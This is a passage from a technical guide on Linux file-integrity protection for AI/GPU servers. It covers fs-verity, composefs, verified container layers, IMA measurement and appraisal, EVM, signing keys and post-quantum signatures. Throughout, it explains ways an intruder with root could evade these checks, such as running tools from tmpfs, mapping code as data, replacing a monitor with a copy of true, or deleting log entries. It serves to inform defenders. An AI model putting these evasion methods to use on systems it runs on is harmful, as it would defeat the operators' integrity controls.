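dm-verity needs a whole read-only image, which doesn't suit files that someone installs and updates separately on a writable disk. fs-verity applies the same kind of tree to one file. When a program asks the kernel to enable it, the kernel builds the tree, stores it with the file, and makes the contents permanently read-only. From then on even root can't edit the file in place, and if someone changes it on the raw disk, reads of the altered part fail.

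The kernel can return the digest of an fs-verity file almost instantly, whatever the file's size, because it computed and stored the digest when fs-verity was enabled on the file. Hashing a 100 GB file from scratch at 2 GB per second would take 50 seconds. The stored digest identifies the contents the file should have, but looking it up doesn't check that the blocks on disk still match. The kernel checks blocks when a program reads them, and returns an error if one is damaged.

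fs-verity computes a file's digest by hashing the root hash together with the file size, the block size, the algorithm and any salt (an extra value mixed into each hash). The root hash alone isn't enough because two different files can have the same one. For example, if a large file's top hash block is H, a second file consisting only of the 4 KiB in H has a single data block, so its root hash is also the hash of H. The fs-verity digest also differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest, so an operator can't compare it with a published checksum.

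fs-verity protects contents only. Root can still change the file's owner and permissions, rename it, or delete it and put another file in its place. The kernel can check a signature on the digest, but the Linux kernel documentation urges great care with this feature because it doesn't require any file to use fs-verity in the first place. An intruder can replace a signed file with an ordinary one, and the kernel will open it without complaint. Something else has to insist on the digest or signature, such as IMA, IPE or a trusted program that opens the file.

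Composefs, a way of assembling a file system from separately stored files, fills this gap for a complete operating system. *sealing with composefs* (2026) explains the steps:

1. The builder creates a small read-only image with every file's name, permissions and expected fs-verity digest. The contents are in a separate store.
2. The builder enables fs-verity on this small image and puts its digest on the kernel command line, ideally inside a signed unified kernel image.
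3. At start-up, the initrd compares the image's digest with the one on the command line before mounting it.
4. Whenever a program opens a file, the kernel compares the file's digest with the one in the image, and returns an error if they differ or the digest is missing.

Like dm-verity, this covers names and permissions as well as contents, but it needs no dedicated partition and lets several versions of the system share identical files. It depends on the command line just as much as dm-verity does, and a single question mark before the digest there turns enforcement off.

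### Verified container layers

On many GPU servers, the serving or training software comes in a container image, so verifying the operating system covers only part of what runs. A container image consists of layers, each an archive of files, which the server stacks to form the container's file system. containerd, a widely used program for downloading images and running containers, normally unpacks the layers into ordinary directories.

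containerd can enable fs-verity on the archives it downloads, and does so automatically where the file system supports it. This gives little protection against an intruder with root. containerd's *Using fs-verity for Content Integrity* says that root can delete an archive and write a new one, that containerd doesn't enforce signatures, and that it only logs a warning if it can't enable the feature. The protection also applies to the archive and not to the unpacked files that the container runs. Servers whose disks use XFS, the default on several distributions, have had no fs-verity at all, though Brauner (2026), in *vfs iomap*, submitted groundwork for it for Linux 7.2.

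A better method is to turn each layer into a read-only disk image and mount it through dm-verity. containerd's *EROFS Snapshotter* describes an optional component that does this. The component appends a hash tree to each layer and saves the root hash in a file next to it. By default, it mounts layers that lack this file without checking them. A stricter mode refuses such layers, but an intruder with root could still replace both the layer and the file, because the root hash is stored on the same disk as the data.

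The root hash has to come from outside the server's control here too. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) describes a system for joint model training in which the machine that stores the container layers is untrusted. The training software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the host. The host can supply any layer, but the virtual machine mounts only layers whose root hashes are on a list in its internal policy. The virtual machine's attestation report identifies the policy, so an outside party can check which list is in force.

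Microsoft uses signatures instead in Azure Linux with OS Guard, a preview system for running containers. It combines a signed root hash for the directory that holds the system's programs, a measured unified kernel image, and signed hashes for container layers. During the preview, the system logs violations of its rules about which programs may run but doesn't block them. Microsoft is replacing it with Azure Container Linux, which also protects the directory of system programs with dm-verity and, according to Microsoft, receives a complete new image every week instead of updates to individual packages.

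### Writable files and data already in memory

A server has to write logs, temporary files and some settings, so it can't run entirely from read-only storage. Microsoft's *Verity Image Recommendations* advise putting these on a separate writable partition, with links to it from the verified file system. dm-verity doesn't check anything on that partition. If it holds service settings or start-up scripts, an intruder can use them to change what approved programs do after every restart, without altering the verified image. An operator should therefore keep such files in the image wherever possible, even though each change then requires a new image and a restart.

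Linux can check writable disks with dm-integrity, which stores a separate check value for each sector. Because dm-integrity has no root hash, an attacker who controls the disk can put back an old sector with its old check value. It also reduces throughput. *Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing* (2026) measured drops by factors of 1.2 and 1.9 at two sizes of one workload, and of about 13% in other tests. Adding encryption can slow the disk more. In confidential virtual machines, *CVM-Store* (2026) found that encrypting and authenticating each block reduced read bandwidth by a further 37% to 56%.

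Both dm-verity and fs-verity check data only when it is read from storage into memory. If an attacker alters the copy of a program in the page cache, the altered code runs even though the disk still matches the root hash. Neither mechanism checks a program that arrives over the network and runs directly from memory.

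## IMA measurement: logging every file that is run

dm-verity and fs-verity check that stored files are intact, but neither keeps a list of the programs that ran. IMA measurement does. It continues measured boot into the running system: the kernel hashes each file that its policy selects, adds an entry to a log and extends PCR 10. It doesn't block anything, which is the job of IMA appraisal.

Reiner Sailer and colleagues at IBM described the design in 2004, and Linux has included IMA since version 2.6.30, released in 2009.

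### One program start

IMA acts at hooks, which are fixed points in the kernel's code where a security component can examine a request before the kernel carries it out. Suppose a service on a GPU server starts the Python interpreter for the first time since the machine came on:

1. The service asks the kernel to run `/usr/bin/python3.12`. Before handing over control, the kernel calls IMA's hook for program execution.
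2. IMA compares the request with its policy, which can refer to the kind of access, the user account and the file system, among other things. If no rule matches, IMA does nothing and the program leaves no entry.
3. If a rule matches, IMA looks up whether it has already measured this file. If it has, and the file hasn't changed as far as the kernel knows, IMA stops here.
4. Otherwise, IMA reads the whole file and hashes it.
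5. IMA combines the digest and the file's path into a log entry, appends the entry to the log, and extends PCR 10 with the entry's hash.
6. The kernel starts Python, whatever the digest was.

The digest would be of little use if somebody could change the file between steps 4 and 6. Sailer, Hallyn and colleagues note in *ima_main.c* that the kernel prevents this for programs. It refuses to run a file that another program has open for writing, or to open a running program's file for writing.

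The kernel also starts the program if IMA can't hash the file. According to the IMA documentation, that failure goes into the system's general audit log, so a verifier that reads only IMA's own log could miss it.

Shared libraries go through a different hook, which the kernel calls when a program maps a file into its memory as executable code. A program can avoid this hook by mapping the file as ordinary data and making that memory executable afterwards. The kernel's locking prevents IMA from hashing the file at that point, and IMA refuses the change only if an appraisal rule covers the file. If only measurement rules apply, the code runs and this step adds no entry to the log.

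### What an entry contains

The entry for Python might look like this, with the digests shortened:

`10 7be1...40c9 ima-ng sha256:c05d...9a12 /usr/bin/python3.12`

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `10` | The PCR that the kernel extended |
| `7be1...40c9` | The hash of the entry, which covers the file's digest and its path |
| `ima-ng` | The template, which sets the format of the remaining fields |
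| `sha256:c05d...9a12` | The hash algorithm and the file's digest |
| `/usr/bin/python3.12` | The file's path |

Other templates add the file's signature, or hold data that isn't a file, such as a kernel command line.

The kernel includes the file's path in what it hashes for each IMA log entry, so a verifier that recomputes the entry's hash will detect a changed path. In the firmware's event log, by contrast, an intruder can edit an entry's description without affecting the verifier's calculation. Protecting the path matters because a signature on a file doesn't cover its name. In an example from the IMA documentation, somebody renames the program `mv`, which moves files, to `rm`, which deletes them. The signature stays valid, but if IMA first measures the program under its new name, the log shows that name.

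The first entry in every log is named `boot_aggregate` instead of a file path, and its digest is a hash of PCRs 0 to 9. A verifier can hash the values of those registers from a quote and compare the result with this entry. If they match, the log belongs to a boot with exactly the firmware, boot loader and kernel measured in those registers.

The boot aggregate doesn't cover everything in measured boot, however. It includes PCR 4, so it changes when the unified kernel image changes, but it leaves out PCR 12 (a command line from outside the image) and PCR 14 (machine-owner keys). The verifier has to request those two registers separately.

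Suppose the log has three entries so far. With the toy hash from the earlier examples, PCR 10 develops like this:

| Entry | Hash of the entry | Calculation | PCR 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `boot_aggregate` | 52 | 0052 mod 97 | 52 |
| `/usr/bin/python3.12` | 17 | 5217 mod 97 | 76 |
| `/usr/sbin/sshd` | 33 | 7633 mod 97 | 67 |

Linux starts many services in parallel, so at the next restart `sshd` may come before Python. PCR 10 then goes from 52 to 92 and ends at 02, although the same programs ran. Nobody can predict the final value the way systemd-measure predicts PCR 11, so tying a disk key to PCR 10 isn't practical, and a verifier has to read the log.

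All of this requires a working TPM when IMA starts. On some machines, including some with Arm processors, the TPM's driver isn't ready in time, so IMA runs without a TPM. In August 2026 the Linux kernel developers added an option to start IMA later on such machines. With this option, IMA may miss files that the kernel uses very early, so the first log entry has a different name to let the verifier detect the late start.

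### Choosing what to log

Without a policy, IMA measures no files. An administrator can load custom rules or select a built-in set by adding `ima_policy=tcb` to the kernel command line. The rules below follow the default policy in the Linux kernel's `/sys/kernel/security/*/ima/policy` (2008), except that one hook has its current name.

| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| `dont_measure fsmagic=0x9fa0` | Skips `/proc`, whose files the kernel generates to report its own status |
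| `dont_measure fsmagic=0x01021994` | Skips tmpfs, a file system that exists only in memory |
| `measure func=BPRM_CHECK` | Logs every program that starts |
| `measure func=MMAP_CHECK mask=MAY_EXEC` | Logs every file that a program maps as executable code, mainly shared libraries |
| `measure func=MODULE_CHECK` | Logs every kernel module |
| `measure func=FIRMWARE_CHECK` | Logs device firmware that the kernel loads from disk |
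| `measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=MAY_READ uid=0` | Logs every file that root opens for reading |

The kernel applies the first matching rule, so the exclusions have to come first. Each number after `fsmagic=` identifies a type of file system.

The tmpfs exclusion keeps thousands of short-lived files out of the log, but in this form it also covers programs. An intruder who copies a tool into tmpfs can run it without leaving an entry. In January 2025 the Linux kernel developers changed the built-in version of this rule and warned that the log might now include files it previously left out. They also noted that some operators may not want the exclusion at all. Custom policies that contain the old rule still have the old behaviour.

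The rule for files read by root covers configuration files and scripts, which can change what a program does as much as its code can. Covering only root's reads is a serious limitation on AI servers, because much of their software is written in Python. When someone runs `python3 serve.py`, the kernel starts the interpreter, which opens the script as an ordinary file. If the service runs under its own non-root account, as recommended, these rules log the interpreter and its compiled libraries but none of the Python code.

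An operator can add a rule for the service's account, but then IMA also hashes every data file the service opens, including the model weights. A newer kernel interface lets an interpreter request the execution check for a script before running it, but this helps only if the interpreter uses the interface.

If the kernel allows policy writes and doesn't require signed policies, root can weaken the policy while the server is running by writing rules straight into the policy file. Until recently, this could happen without any record of the new rules. Linux kernel developers closed this gap in August 2026. With suitable rules in place, IMA now measures the text that root writes before interpreting it, even if the kernel then rejects it, and measures the complete policy when it takes effect. On older kernels, an operator should require a signed policy.

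### When the kernel hashes a file again

IMA keeps a note of each file it has measured to avoid hashing a program every time it starts, which may be thousands of times a day on a busy server. When the last program that had the file open for writing closes it, IMA checks whether the contents have changed. If they have, IMA discards the note, and the next access triggers a new measurement.

IMA normally adds an entry only if the log doesn't already contain an identical one, even after hashing a file again. Suppose an intruder replaces a program with a malicious version, runs it once and then restores the original. The log has an entry for each version, but running the restored original adds nothing. The log therefore shows which versions ran, but not how often each one ran or which is running now. A kernel build option allows duplicate entries, which makes the log longer.

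IMA relies largely on the file system to detect changes. Many file systems keep a counter for each file, called `i_version`, which increases whenever the file changes. Hauer reported that on file systems without this counter, IMA used to measure a file only once and miss every later change. Since Hauer's fix, IMA treats a file as changed if it can't check.

This assumption caused a problem when the XFS file system changed how it reports changes. IMA had stopped reading the counter directly and was requesting it from the file system instead. From Linux 6.13, XFS used more precise timestamps to track changes and no longer returned the counter on request. In a kernel patch series titled *ima*, Lawler (2026) showed the result on a stacked file system, the kind containers use to combine their layers. The test runs one program three times, which should produce one audit record, but affected kernels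 produce several. Because XFS reported no counter, IMA stored a zero. It then compared this zero with the real counter at each access, so the file always appeared to have changed.

Lawler first reported in December 2025 that IMA could no longer track the counter correctly, which could also have meant that it was missing changes. Zohar (2026), who maintains IMA, asked in the same discussion whether the problem was too many measurements, too few, or both. Sassu (2026) then altered a file in the lower of two stacked XFS file systems and found that IMA still detected the change. The evidence indicates that the fault wasted time but didn't hide altered programs, at least on stacked file systems.

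Lawler proposed using the time of a file's last change when the counter was unavailable. Zohar's fix instead goes back to reading the counter directly if the file system doesn't report it, and assumes the file has changed if there is no counter. Zohar submitted the fix in April 2026. It is in Linux 7.1, and the developers also marked it for older supported kernels. Until an operator installs it, a container host that uses XFS and IMA may hash the same programs again at every start.

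Another fault could leave an outdated note in place, because IMA didn't discard it when a program truncated (shortened) the file. Linux's *CVE-2026-74592* (2026) lists this as a vulnerability, and the fix makes IMA measure the file again at the next access.

IMA can also miss changes to programs on shared network storage. Its usual test for changes runs when a local program closes a file it was writing, so the test probably never runs when another machine makes the change. The kernel identifies some file systems as ones where it can't detect changes, and IMA can hash files on those at every access.

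### Files that change while in use

The kernel stops anyone from writing to a running program's file, but it doesn't generally do this for libraries, scripts or configuration files. Another program may therefore change one of them around the time IMA hashes it, and the digest may not match what the reader gets. IMA can't prevent this, but it records two situations in which it could happen, which it calls violations:

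- **Open writers:** a program opens a file for reading while another has it open for writing. The writer could change the file during or after the measurement.
- **Time of measure, time of use (ToMToU):** a program opens a file for writing while another still has it open for reading. IMA has already measured the file, but the reader may now get different contents.

For a violation, the log entry contains zeros instead of a hash, and the kernel extends PCR 10 with a value of all ones. A verifier has to make the same substitution when it recalculates PCR 10 from the log, or the result won't match.

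A violation means that IMA can't guarantee that the file's digest is accurate, not that anyone changed the file. Most violations are probably harmless. In the IMA documentation's example, an administrator searched the audit log with `grep` as root while the system was still writing to it. A verifier that rejected servers for every violation would reject this one for ordinary maintenance. But an intruder can deliberately cause a violation to hide what a program has read, so the verifier can't safely ignore them all.

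The better solution is to keep constantly changing files out of the policy. The Linux kernel's examples exclude log files this way, using labels from SELinux, a Linux access-control system. A violation on a library or script is then unusual enough to investigate.

### Starting a new kernel without a restart

Large servers can take minutes to run their firmware at boot, and kexec saves that time by skipping it. Because kexec doesn't reset the PCRs, PCR 10 still contains everything that the old kernel logged, while the new kernel would normally begin with an empty log. A verifier that received only the new log couldn't reproduce the register's value.

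A kernel build option solves this by carrying the old log over to the new kernel. With kexec, an administrator first loads the new kernel into memory and switches to it later, perhaps much later. Before Linux 6.16, the old kernel copied the log at the loading step, so any program that started between the two steps was in PCR 10 but missing from the copy. A server that had not been tampered with could therefore fail verification after an ordinary update.

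According to Torvalds's merge notes, Linux 6.16 reserves memory for the log when it loads the new kernel but copies the log only at the switch, after TPM activity has stopped. It also adds a log entry at each step. The reserved memory needs room for entries added after loading, but the default extra space is only half a page, or 2 KiB on x86. That holds about twenty entries at roughly 100 bytes each. Raising this limit, which can go up to 40 KiB, is safer for operators who load kernels long before switching to them.

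IMA can also measure the new kernel, its initial file system and its command line, each under a separate rule. These rules matter because, during a kexec, the old kernel takes over the boot loader's role in measured boot. The new kernel's settings determine its IMA policy, so an intruder could start a kernel that measures nothing. If the old kernel's policy includes these rules, the log will at least show which kernel and command line the intruder used.

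### Removing old entries

The log is in kernel memory, and until recently nothing could remove entries from it before a restart. At 100 bytes each, a million entries take up 100 MB when exported, and somewhat more in the kernel's own structures. That is little for a GPU server with a terabyte of memory, but a verifier that reads the whole log each time has much more to process as the log grows. Servers that run for months and often receive new container images will have the longest logs.

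Linux 7.2 lets a privileged program remove entries. Zohar warned that this breaks remote attestation unless something preserves the removed entries, so the feature is behind a build option. In a message that Zohar quotes, Lakshmi Ramasubramanian describes how a server might use it:

1. A program on the server locks the log against changes by other programs, although the kernel can still add entries.
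2. It reads a quote and the log, and sends both to the verifier.
3. Once the verifier has processed the entries, the program tells the kernel to delete that number of entries from the start of the log.

An intruder with root could use the same feature to delete the log entry for a malicious program. PCR 10 would still include that entry, so the remaining log wouldn't match the PCR unless the verifier already had a copy of the deleted part. Without that copy, the verifier would detect the mismatch but couldn't tell from the log what was deleted.

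By default, the kernel keeps the hashes of deleted entries to detect duplicates. An administrator can have it discard the hashes too, which frees more memory but allows deleted entries to be logged again.

### What measurement costs

*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud*, by Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues (2019), reports a stress test in which the researchers compiled the Linux kernel with and without IMA, using different numbers of threads. Compilation opens a very large number of files and runs many programs. The IMA policy logged everything that ran and everything that root read, so they compiled as root to have all of it measured. They found no noticeable overhead.

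The test servers had no TPM chip, so the researchers simulated its delay using timings from another machine. Compilation is also a favorable workload for IMA, because the source files are small and the same few tools run thousands of times but are each hashed only once.

GPU servers have much larger files. At the 2 GB per second assumed earlier, a 1 GB library adds half a second the first time a program loads it. Under the rules above, a program running as root that opens a 100 GB weights file has to wait 50 seconds before it can read any of it. Running the service under its own account avoids this delay, but the log then omits the Python code as well as the weights.

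fs-verity offers a way around the problem. An IMA rule with `digest_type=verity` logs the file's stored fs-verity digest, so IMA doesn't have to read the weights first.

Extending the TPM may take longer than hashing a small file. If each extension takes 5 milliseconds, a plausible figure for a separate chip, 10,000 new entries add 50 seconds, mostly while the system and its containers are starting. After that, a service that keeps running the same code adds few entries and causes almost no further delay.

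IMA used to have an option to hash files on separate cryptographic hardware. Biggers removed it in March 2026, explaining in the Linux kernel's change log that moving data to and from that hardware was quite slow compared with hashing on a modern processor. The option's code also had several bugs, one of which could produce an incorrect hash.

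## IMA appraisal and EVM: refusing files without a valid signature

IMA measurement logs an unapproved program but still lets it run, whereas IMA appraisal blocks it. Appraisal uses the same hooks and policy file, but the kernel also checks each file against a stored hash or signature and denies access if the check fails.

### One refused program

Suppose an intruder with root replaces `/usr/sbin/sshd`, the program that handles remote logins, with a version that accepts a secret password. The intruder also copies the original's signature onto the new file. The server's policy contains this rule:

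`appraise func=BPRM_CHECK appraise_type=imasig`

1. The system restarts the login service and asks the kernel to run `sshd`. The kernel calls IMA's hook for program execution, and the rule matches.
2. IMA hashes the file and reads `security.ima`, one of its extended attributes. These are named pieces of data that the file system keeps with a file, next to its owner and permissions.
3. The attribute holds the signature, the name of the hash algorithm and a short identifier for the signer's public key. IMA looks for that key on the `.ima` keyring.
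4. IMA finds the key, but the signature belongs to the original file's digest and doesn't match the new one.
5. The kernel returns "Permission denied", and the altered program never starts.

The kernel also writes the reason to the audit log. openEuler's *Common Issues and Solutions*, a guide for a Linux distribution that supports appraisal, shows `cause=invalid-signature` for a failure like this one. A file with no signature produces `cause=IMA-signature-required`. If a check succeeds, the kernel caches the result until the file changes.

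This rule covers only programs that the kernel starts directly. Libraries and kernel modules need their own rules. Python scripts need a `FILE_CHECK` rule, which also requires signatures on every log and data file that the matching accounts open. The built-in policy `appraise_tcb` covers only files that root owns, so an intruder with an ordinary account can still run a downloaded tool.

### Stored hashes and signatures

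Without `appraise_type`, a rule also accepts a plain hash in `security.ima`, and the server can write that hash itself. According to the IMA documentation, the kernel updates the stored hash when the last program writing to the file closes it. If root edits a program, the kernel stores the new hash and the edited program passes appraisal.

A stored hash detects changes made while Linux wasn't running, for instance by someone who removed the disk. But that person could calculate the new hash and write it into the file's extended attribute, unless EVM protects that attribute. Hashes suit configuration files that have to change, while programs should have signatures made with a private key on another machine.

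A rule can also limit which hash algorithms it accepts. By default, it accepts any algorithm compiled into the kernel, which may include SHA-1. An insider can construct two files with the same SHA-1 digest, have the harmless one signed and run the other. According to the Linux kernel change log, adding `appraise_algos=sha256,sha384` to a rule blocks files that use any other algorithm.

### Fix, log and enforce modes

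The kernel command line sets the mode through `ima_appraise=`:

- **Fix** writes the correct hash into `security.ima` if it is wrong or missing. An administrator typically starts the server once in this mode and reads every file to label it. Fix mode can't create signatures, because the private key is elsewhere.
- **Log** records failures but allows access. openEuler recommends it for recovering a server that won't start.
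- **Enforce** denies access.

An intruder who could choose the mode could restart the server in fix mode and have the kernel approve altered files that rely on hashes. Linux therefore ignores requests for any mode weaker than enforce when Secure Boot is on. Coiby Xu of Red Hat wrote the same restriction for EVM's fix mode, and Zohar (2026), in *[GIT PULL] integrity*, submitted it for Linux 7.1. Restricting the mode also blocks openEuler's recovery method, so an operator should test a new policy in log mode before turning Secure Boot on.

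### Appended signatures and sigv3

A signature can also go at the end of the file. Linux uses these appended signatures for kernel modules. IMA accepts them for modules and for kernels started through kexec, but not under `FILE_CHECK` rules. They survive copying to a file system without extended attributes. A module can have both kinds of signature, so an operator can put its own in an extended attribute of a module that the distributor has already signed.

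The attribute's signature format changed in 2026 because of a design error. In the old format, version 2, the signer signs the file's digest. In version 3, or sigv3, which originally covered only fs-verity digests, the signer puts the digest into a small structure with one byte for its type and one for the hash algorithm, then signs a hash of that structure.

In February 2026, Biggers pointed out that IMA couldn't distinguish version 2 signatures from version 3 signatures. Under version 3, the signer signs the hash of a structure, which is 34 bytes long with SHA-256. If someone saves those 34 bytes as a file, the file's digest equals the signed hash, so the same signature is valid for the file under version 2. This doesn't require any weakness in the hash function.

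The IMA developer Stefan Berger replied that such a file would be useless, since it holds only two bytes and a digest. The reverse case is more worrying, because an attacker who persuades a signing service to sign a harmless-looking 34-byte file under version 2 also gets a valid signature for the program whose digest is in that file. This matters most to companies whose signing service accepts files from many employees.

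Linux 7.1 extended version 3 signatures to ordinary file digests. Rules with `appraise_type=sigv3`, which previously worked only for fs-verity digests, can now cover these too, and they reject the old format. The older `imasig` option still accepts both formats, so the problem remains until an operator re-signs every file and changes the rules. The first release rejected `sigv3` in rules for modules and kexec, but the developers fixed this later in April.

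### EVM: protecting owner, permissions and labels

A signature on a file's contents doesn't cover its metadata. An intruder who takes the disk out of a server could mark a signed program to run with root's privileges whoever starts it, and the signature would stay valid. EVM detects this with a second attribute, `security.evm`, which covers:

- the `security.ima` attribute, and through it the contents
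- labels from access-control systems such as SELinux
- capabilities, which give a program selected root privileges
- the owner, group and permissions

The attribute has two forms. The first is an HMAC, a keyed hash that only a holder of the secret key can calculate. The kernel has the key, so it recalculates the HMAC whenever root changes a file's permissions. Like a stored hash, an HMAC protects only against changes made while Linux isn't running.

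EVM's HMAC key is stored encrypted on the disk, and the TPM decrypts the master key that protects it. According to the IMA documentation, this step typically requires neither a password nor particular PCR values. Someone who starts a different operating system on the same server could therefore probably get the key and create valid HMACs.

The HMAC also covers the file's inode number, which identifies the file within its file system. This prevents an attacker from copying one file's contents and attributes over another on a removed disk, and also ties the HMAC to one installation.

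The second form, a portable signature, leaves out the inode number so that a distributor can include it in a package. Because the private key isn't on the server, root can't create a new signature after changing the metadata. Portable signatures are the better choice for programs on servers that hold model weights.

EVM is off by default. An administrator turns it on during start-up by writing a number to a special file. The value `0x80000002` enables only signatures and locks the setting until the next restart. Once enabled, EVM runs only when a component such as IMA appraises a file.

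### One approved program in place of another

Neither IMA nor EVM checks a file's name. Linux stores names in directories, separately from the files, so renaming a file changes nothing that either signature covers. The inode number also stays the same, so an HMAC remains valid.

An intruder with root can use this to disable a security program. `/usr/bin/true` is a standard program that does nothing and reports success. If the intruder copies it, with its attributes, over the intrusion detection program, the kernel finds a valid signature and runs the copy. To the service manager, the program appears to have started and finished normally.

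A verifier can detect the swap from the path in IMA's measurement log. dm-verity and composefs prevent it on the server itself because they also protect file names.

### Which keys can approve files

The kernel accepts a certificate into the `.ima` keyring only if a key it already trusts has signed the certificate, so root can't add an arbitrary key. The table shows which keyrings the kernel can use to verify new keys.

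| Keyring | Source of its keys | Can vouch for `.ima` keys | Can vouch for `.evm` keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.builtin_trusted_keys` | Compiled into the kernel | Yes | Yes |
| `.secondary_trusted_keys` | Added later, if a key on this, the built-in or the machine keyring has signed them | Yes | Yes |
| `.machine` | Machine-owner keys, if the kernel build allows it | Yes | Not directly |
| `.platform` | Firmware keys and the remaining machine-owner keys | No | No |

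Machine-owner keys let an operator sign its own software while using a distributor's kernel. The operator enrols one certificate through the start-up menu and uses the matching private key to sign a second certificate, which a start-up script loads onto `.ima`. According to openEuler, the kernel has refused certificates on `.ima` that can sign other certificates since Linux 6.6, so a key there can approve files but not more keys.

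The drawback is that anyone else who enrols a machine-owner key can then approve any program. An operator that builds its own kernel can avoid this by compiling in its certificate and disabling the machine keyring. Otherwise, a verifier should check PCR 14, and IMA can log each key as it is added. The whole method assumes that nobody steals a private signing key.

Linux lists revoked keys and file hashes in its `.blacklist` keyring, which includes the firmware's deny list and can include a list compiled into the kernel. Revoking a key blocks every file signed with it, which for a distributor's key means nearly the whole system. Revoking a single file's hash is more practical, but until 2023 this worked only for files with appended signatures. It now works for every appraised file.

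### Old programs with valid signatures

IMA does not check the version of a signed file, so an intruder with root can install an old release of a program from the distributor's archive, with its original signature, and run it. If that release has a known flaw, the intruder can exploit it to run other code inside the approved program. IMA does not block this because the intruder never has to load an unsigned file.

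Old kernels are the most serious case. If the policy accepts any kernel that the distributor signed, root can use kexec to start one with a known vulnerability and take control of it. In 2021, Raphael Gianotti of Microsoft added an IMA log entry for the kernel's version so that a verifier can reject servers running outdated kernels.

On the server, only the blacklist stops an old program, and few operators will list the hash of every vulnerable release. A verifier with a list of current digests detects more old programs, but only after they have started. An image protected by dm-verity contains one version of each program, which narrows the problem if an IPE rule also blocks programs from anywhere else.

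### Labelling every file

A fresh installation of CentOS Stream 10, a distribution closely related to Red Hat's, has 27,346 files in the directory that holds most of its software, and each needs its own signature. Red Hat and CentOS sign the files in their packages, so for those the operator mainly has to install the signatures and load the key. The operator has to sign everything from elsewhere, including Python packages and its own code. Some archive and copying tools also drop extended attributes, and the kernel then refuses the copied files. openSUSE's *SDB:Ima evm* documents both IMA and EVM for that distribution.

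According to openEuler, a missing certificate or incorrect signature can stop a server from starting. Packages from a later openEuler release can also fail to install because the distribution changed its signing key. Appraising kexec kernels can break kdump, the service that saves memory after a crash, until an administrator changes how kdump loads its kernel.

Digest lists reduce the labelling work. For each package, openEuler supplies a signed list of file digests. The kernel loads the lists during start-up and allows a file if its digest appears in one of them, so individual files need no signatures. The lists can also cover file attributes.

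openEuler's kernel stops accepting any new lists after one with an invalid signature, until the next restart. That is a safe response to tampering, but it means an intruder with root could block legitimate updates by loading one bad list. Old lists also keep their valid signatures, so digest lists don't solve the problem of old programs.

### Moving to post-quantum signatures

Nearly all the signatures described so far use RSA or elliptic curves. An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key and use it to sign any program. Quantum computers would affect hashes much less, so PCRs and dm-verity's hash trees can stay as they are if they use SHA-256 or stronger.

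*Module signing and post-quantum crypto public key algorithms* (Howells, 2025) opened the discussion among Linux developers by listing what depended on RSA, including module signing, kexec and IMA. Sorce (2025), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, replied that government rules made the move to post-quantum algorithms unavoidable, even for people who don't believe in quantum computers.

The developers chose ML-DSA, a signature algorithm that the American standards agency NIST published in 2024. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'keys-next-20260206'* (2026) added it for modules and kexec images. Adding it to IMA was harder because, as Howells (2026) noted in *IMA and PQC*, ML-DSA normally processes the whole file and produces no separate digest for IMA to record in the TPM.

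Berger suggested HashML-DSA, a standard variant that signs a digest. Biggers considered it unnecessary, because the sigv3 structure already identifies the digest and its type, and he wanted the ambiguity between formats fixed first. Linux 7.2 largely follows his view. It supports ML-DSA for IMA and EVM, but only with sigv3, according to Zohar, and IMA still calculates the file's digest as before.

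#### Speed and size

An ML-DSA-65 signature, the middle of three sizes, takes 3,309 bytes, compared with about 100 for the P-384 elliptic-curve signatures Red Hat uses now. Xu (2026) signed every file in the CentOS directory and found that the signatures took up an extra 189 MB on a 50 GB disk. Checking all the files was 10–12% faster than with P-384, while signing them was 25–30% slower. The slower signing is worth accepting because files are signed once but checked on every server.

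Johannes Wiesböck and two colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC had already tested several post-quantum algorithms on four file systems. Their prototype, included in the institute's *PQC-IMA* (2025), measures disk use, start-up time and the time to open a browser on web-server and desktop images in virtual machines. They concluded that ML-DSA-65 offered the best combination of security, speed and disk use.

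The space for extended attributes limits the size of signatures. The ext4 file system gives a file's extended attributes one block, usually 4 KiB. One ML-DSA-65 signature fits, and often uses no extra disk space because ext4 had already allocated the block. Larger signatures require a file-system option called `EA_INODE`.

This limit affects careful operators most. A file with both an IMA and an EVM signature needs at least 6,618 bytes, which is more than one block. ML-DSA-87, the largest version and the one the US National Security Agency (NSA) requires for national security systems, needs 4,627 bytes for a single signature. These operators should enable the option when they create the file system.

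#### Firmware and TPMs

A kernel update can change the signature algorithms that Linux uses, but Secure Boot depends on the motherboard's firmware, and a TPM's signing keys depend on the TPM. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) starts from this problem, since the first trusted code on a machine relies on the same kinds of signature, which quantum computers could break. If the firmware can't check post-quantum signatures such as ML-DSA, an attacker who can forge the older kind could load a forged boot loader and kernel, and the real kernel's post-quantum checks wouldn't prevent this. A server bought today may still be running in the 2030s, so operators should ask manufacturers now whether an update can add the new algorithms.

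NIST's timetable gives them some years. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026) set out the final plan in October. The plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). NIST will disallow them after 2035, with a 2031 milestone for signatures in federal agencies, according to *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026).

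#### The warnings of late 2026

At the start of December, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their transition to post-quantum cryptography immediately, because AI companies had privately reported discoveries that weaken some cryptography already in use. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes the NSA's instruction to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. A source also told Schneier that P-256, a very common curve, was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which means it is weaker than expected but not necessarily open to practical attack. The American cybersecurity agency CISA saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

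Red Hat's P-384 file signatures are therefore not among those the NSA flagged. TPMs are a greater concern, since many sign their quotes with P-256. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin points out in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the NSA still accepts RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits. Secure Boot certificates typically have 2,048-bit keys, which are too short.

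In the same week, the AI company Anthropic published an attack on problems involving structured lattices, the mathematics behind the replacement, ML-DSA. Bellovin thinks the attack has little immediate practical relevance because it would need an impossibly large quantum computer. NIST (2026) assessed the result, said it remained confident in its standards, and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans.

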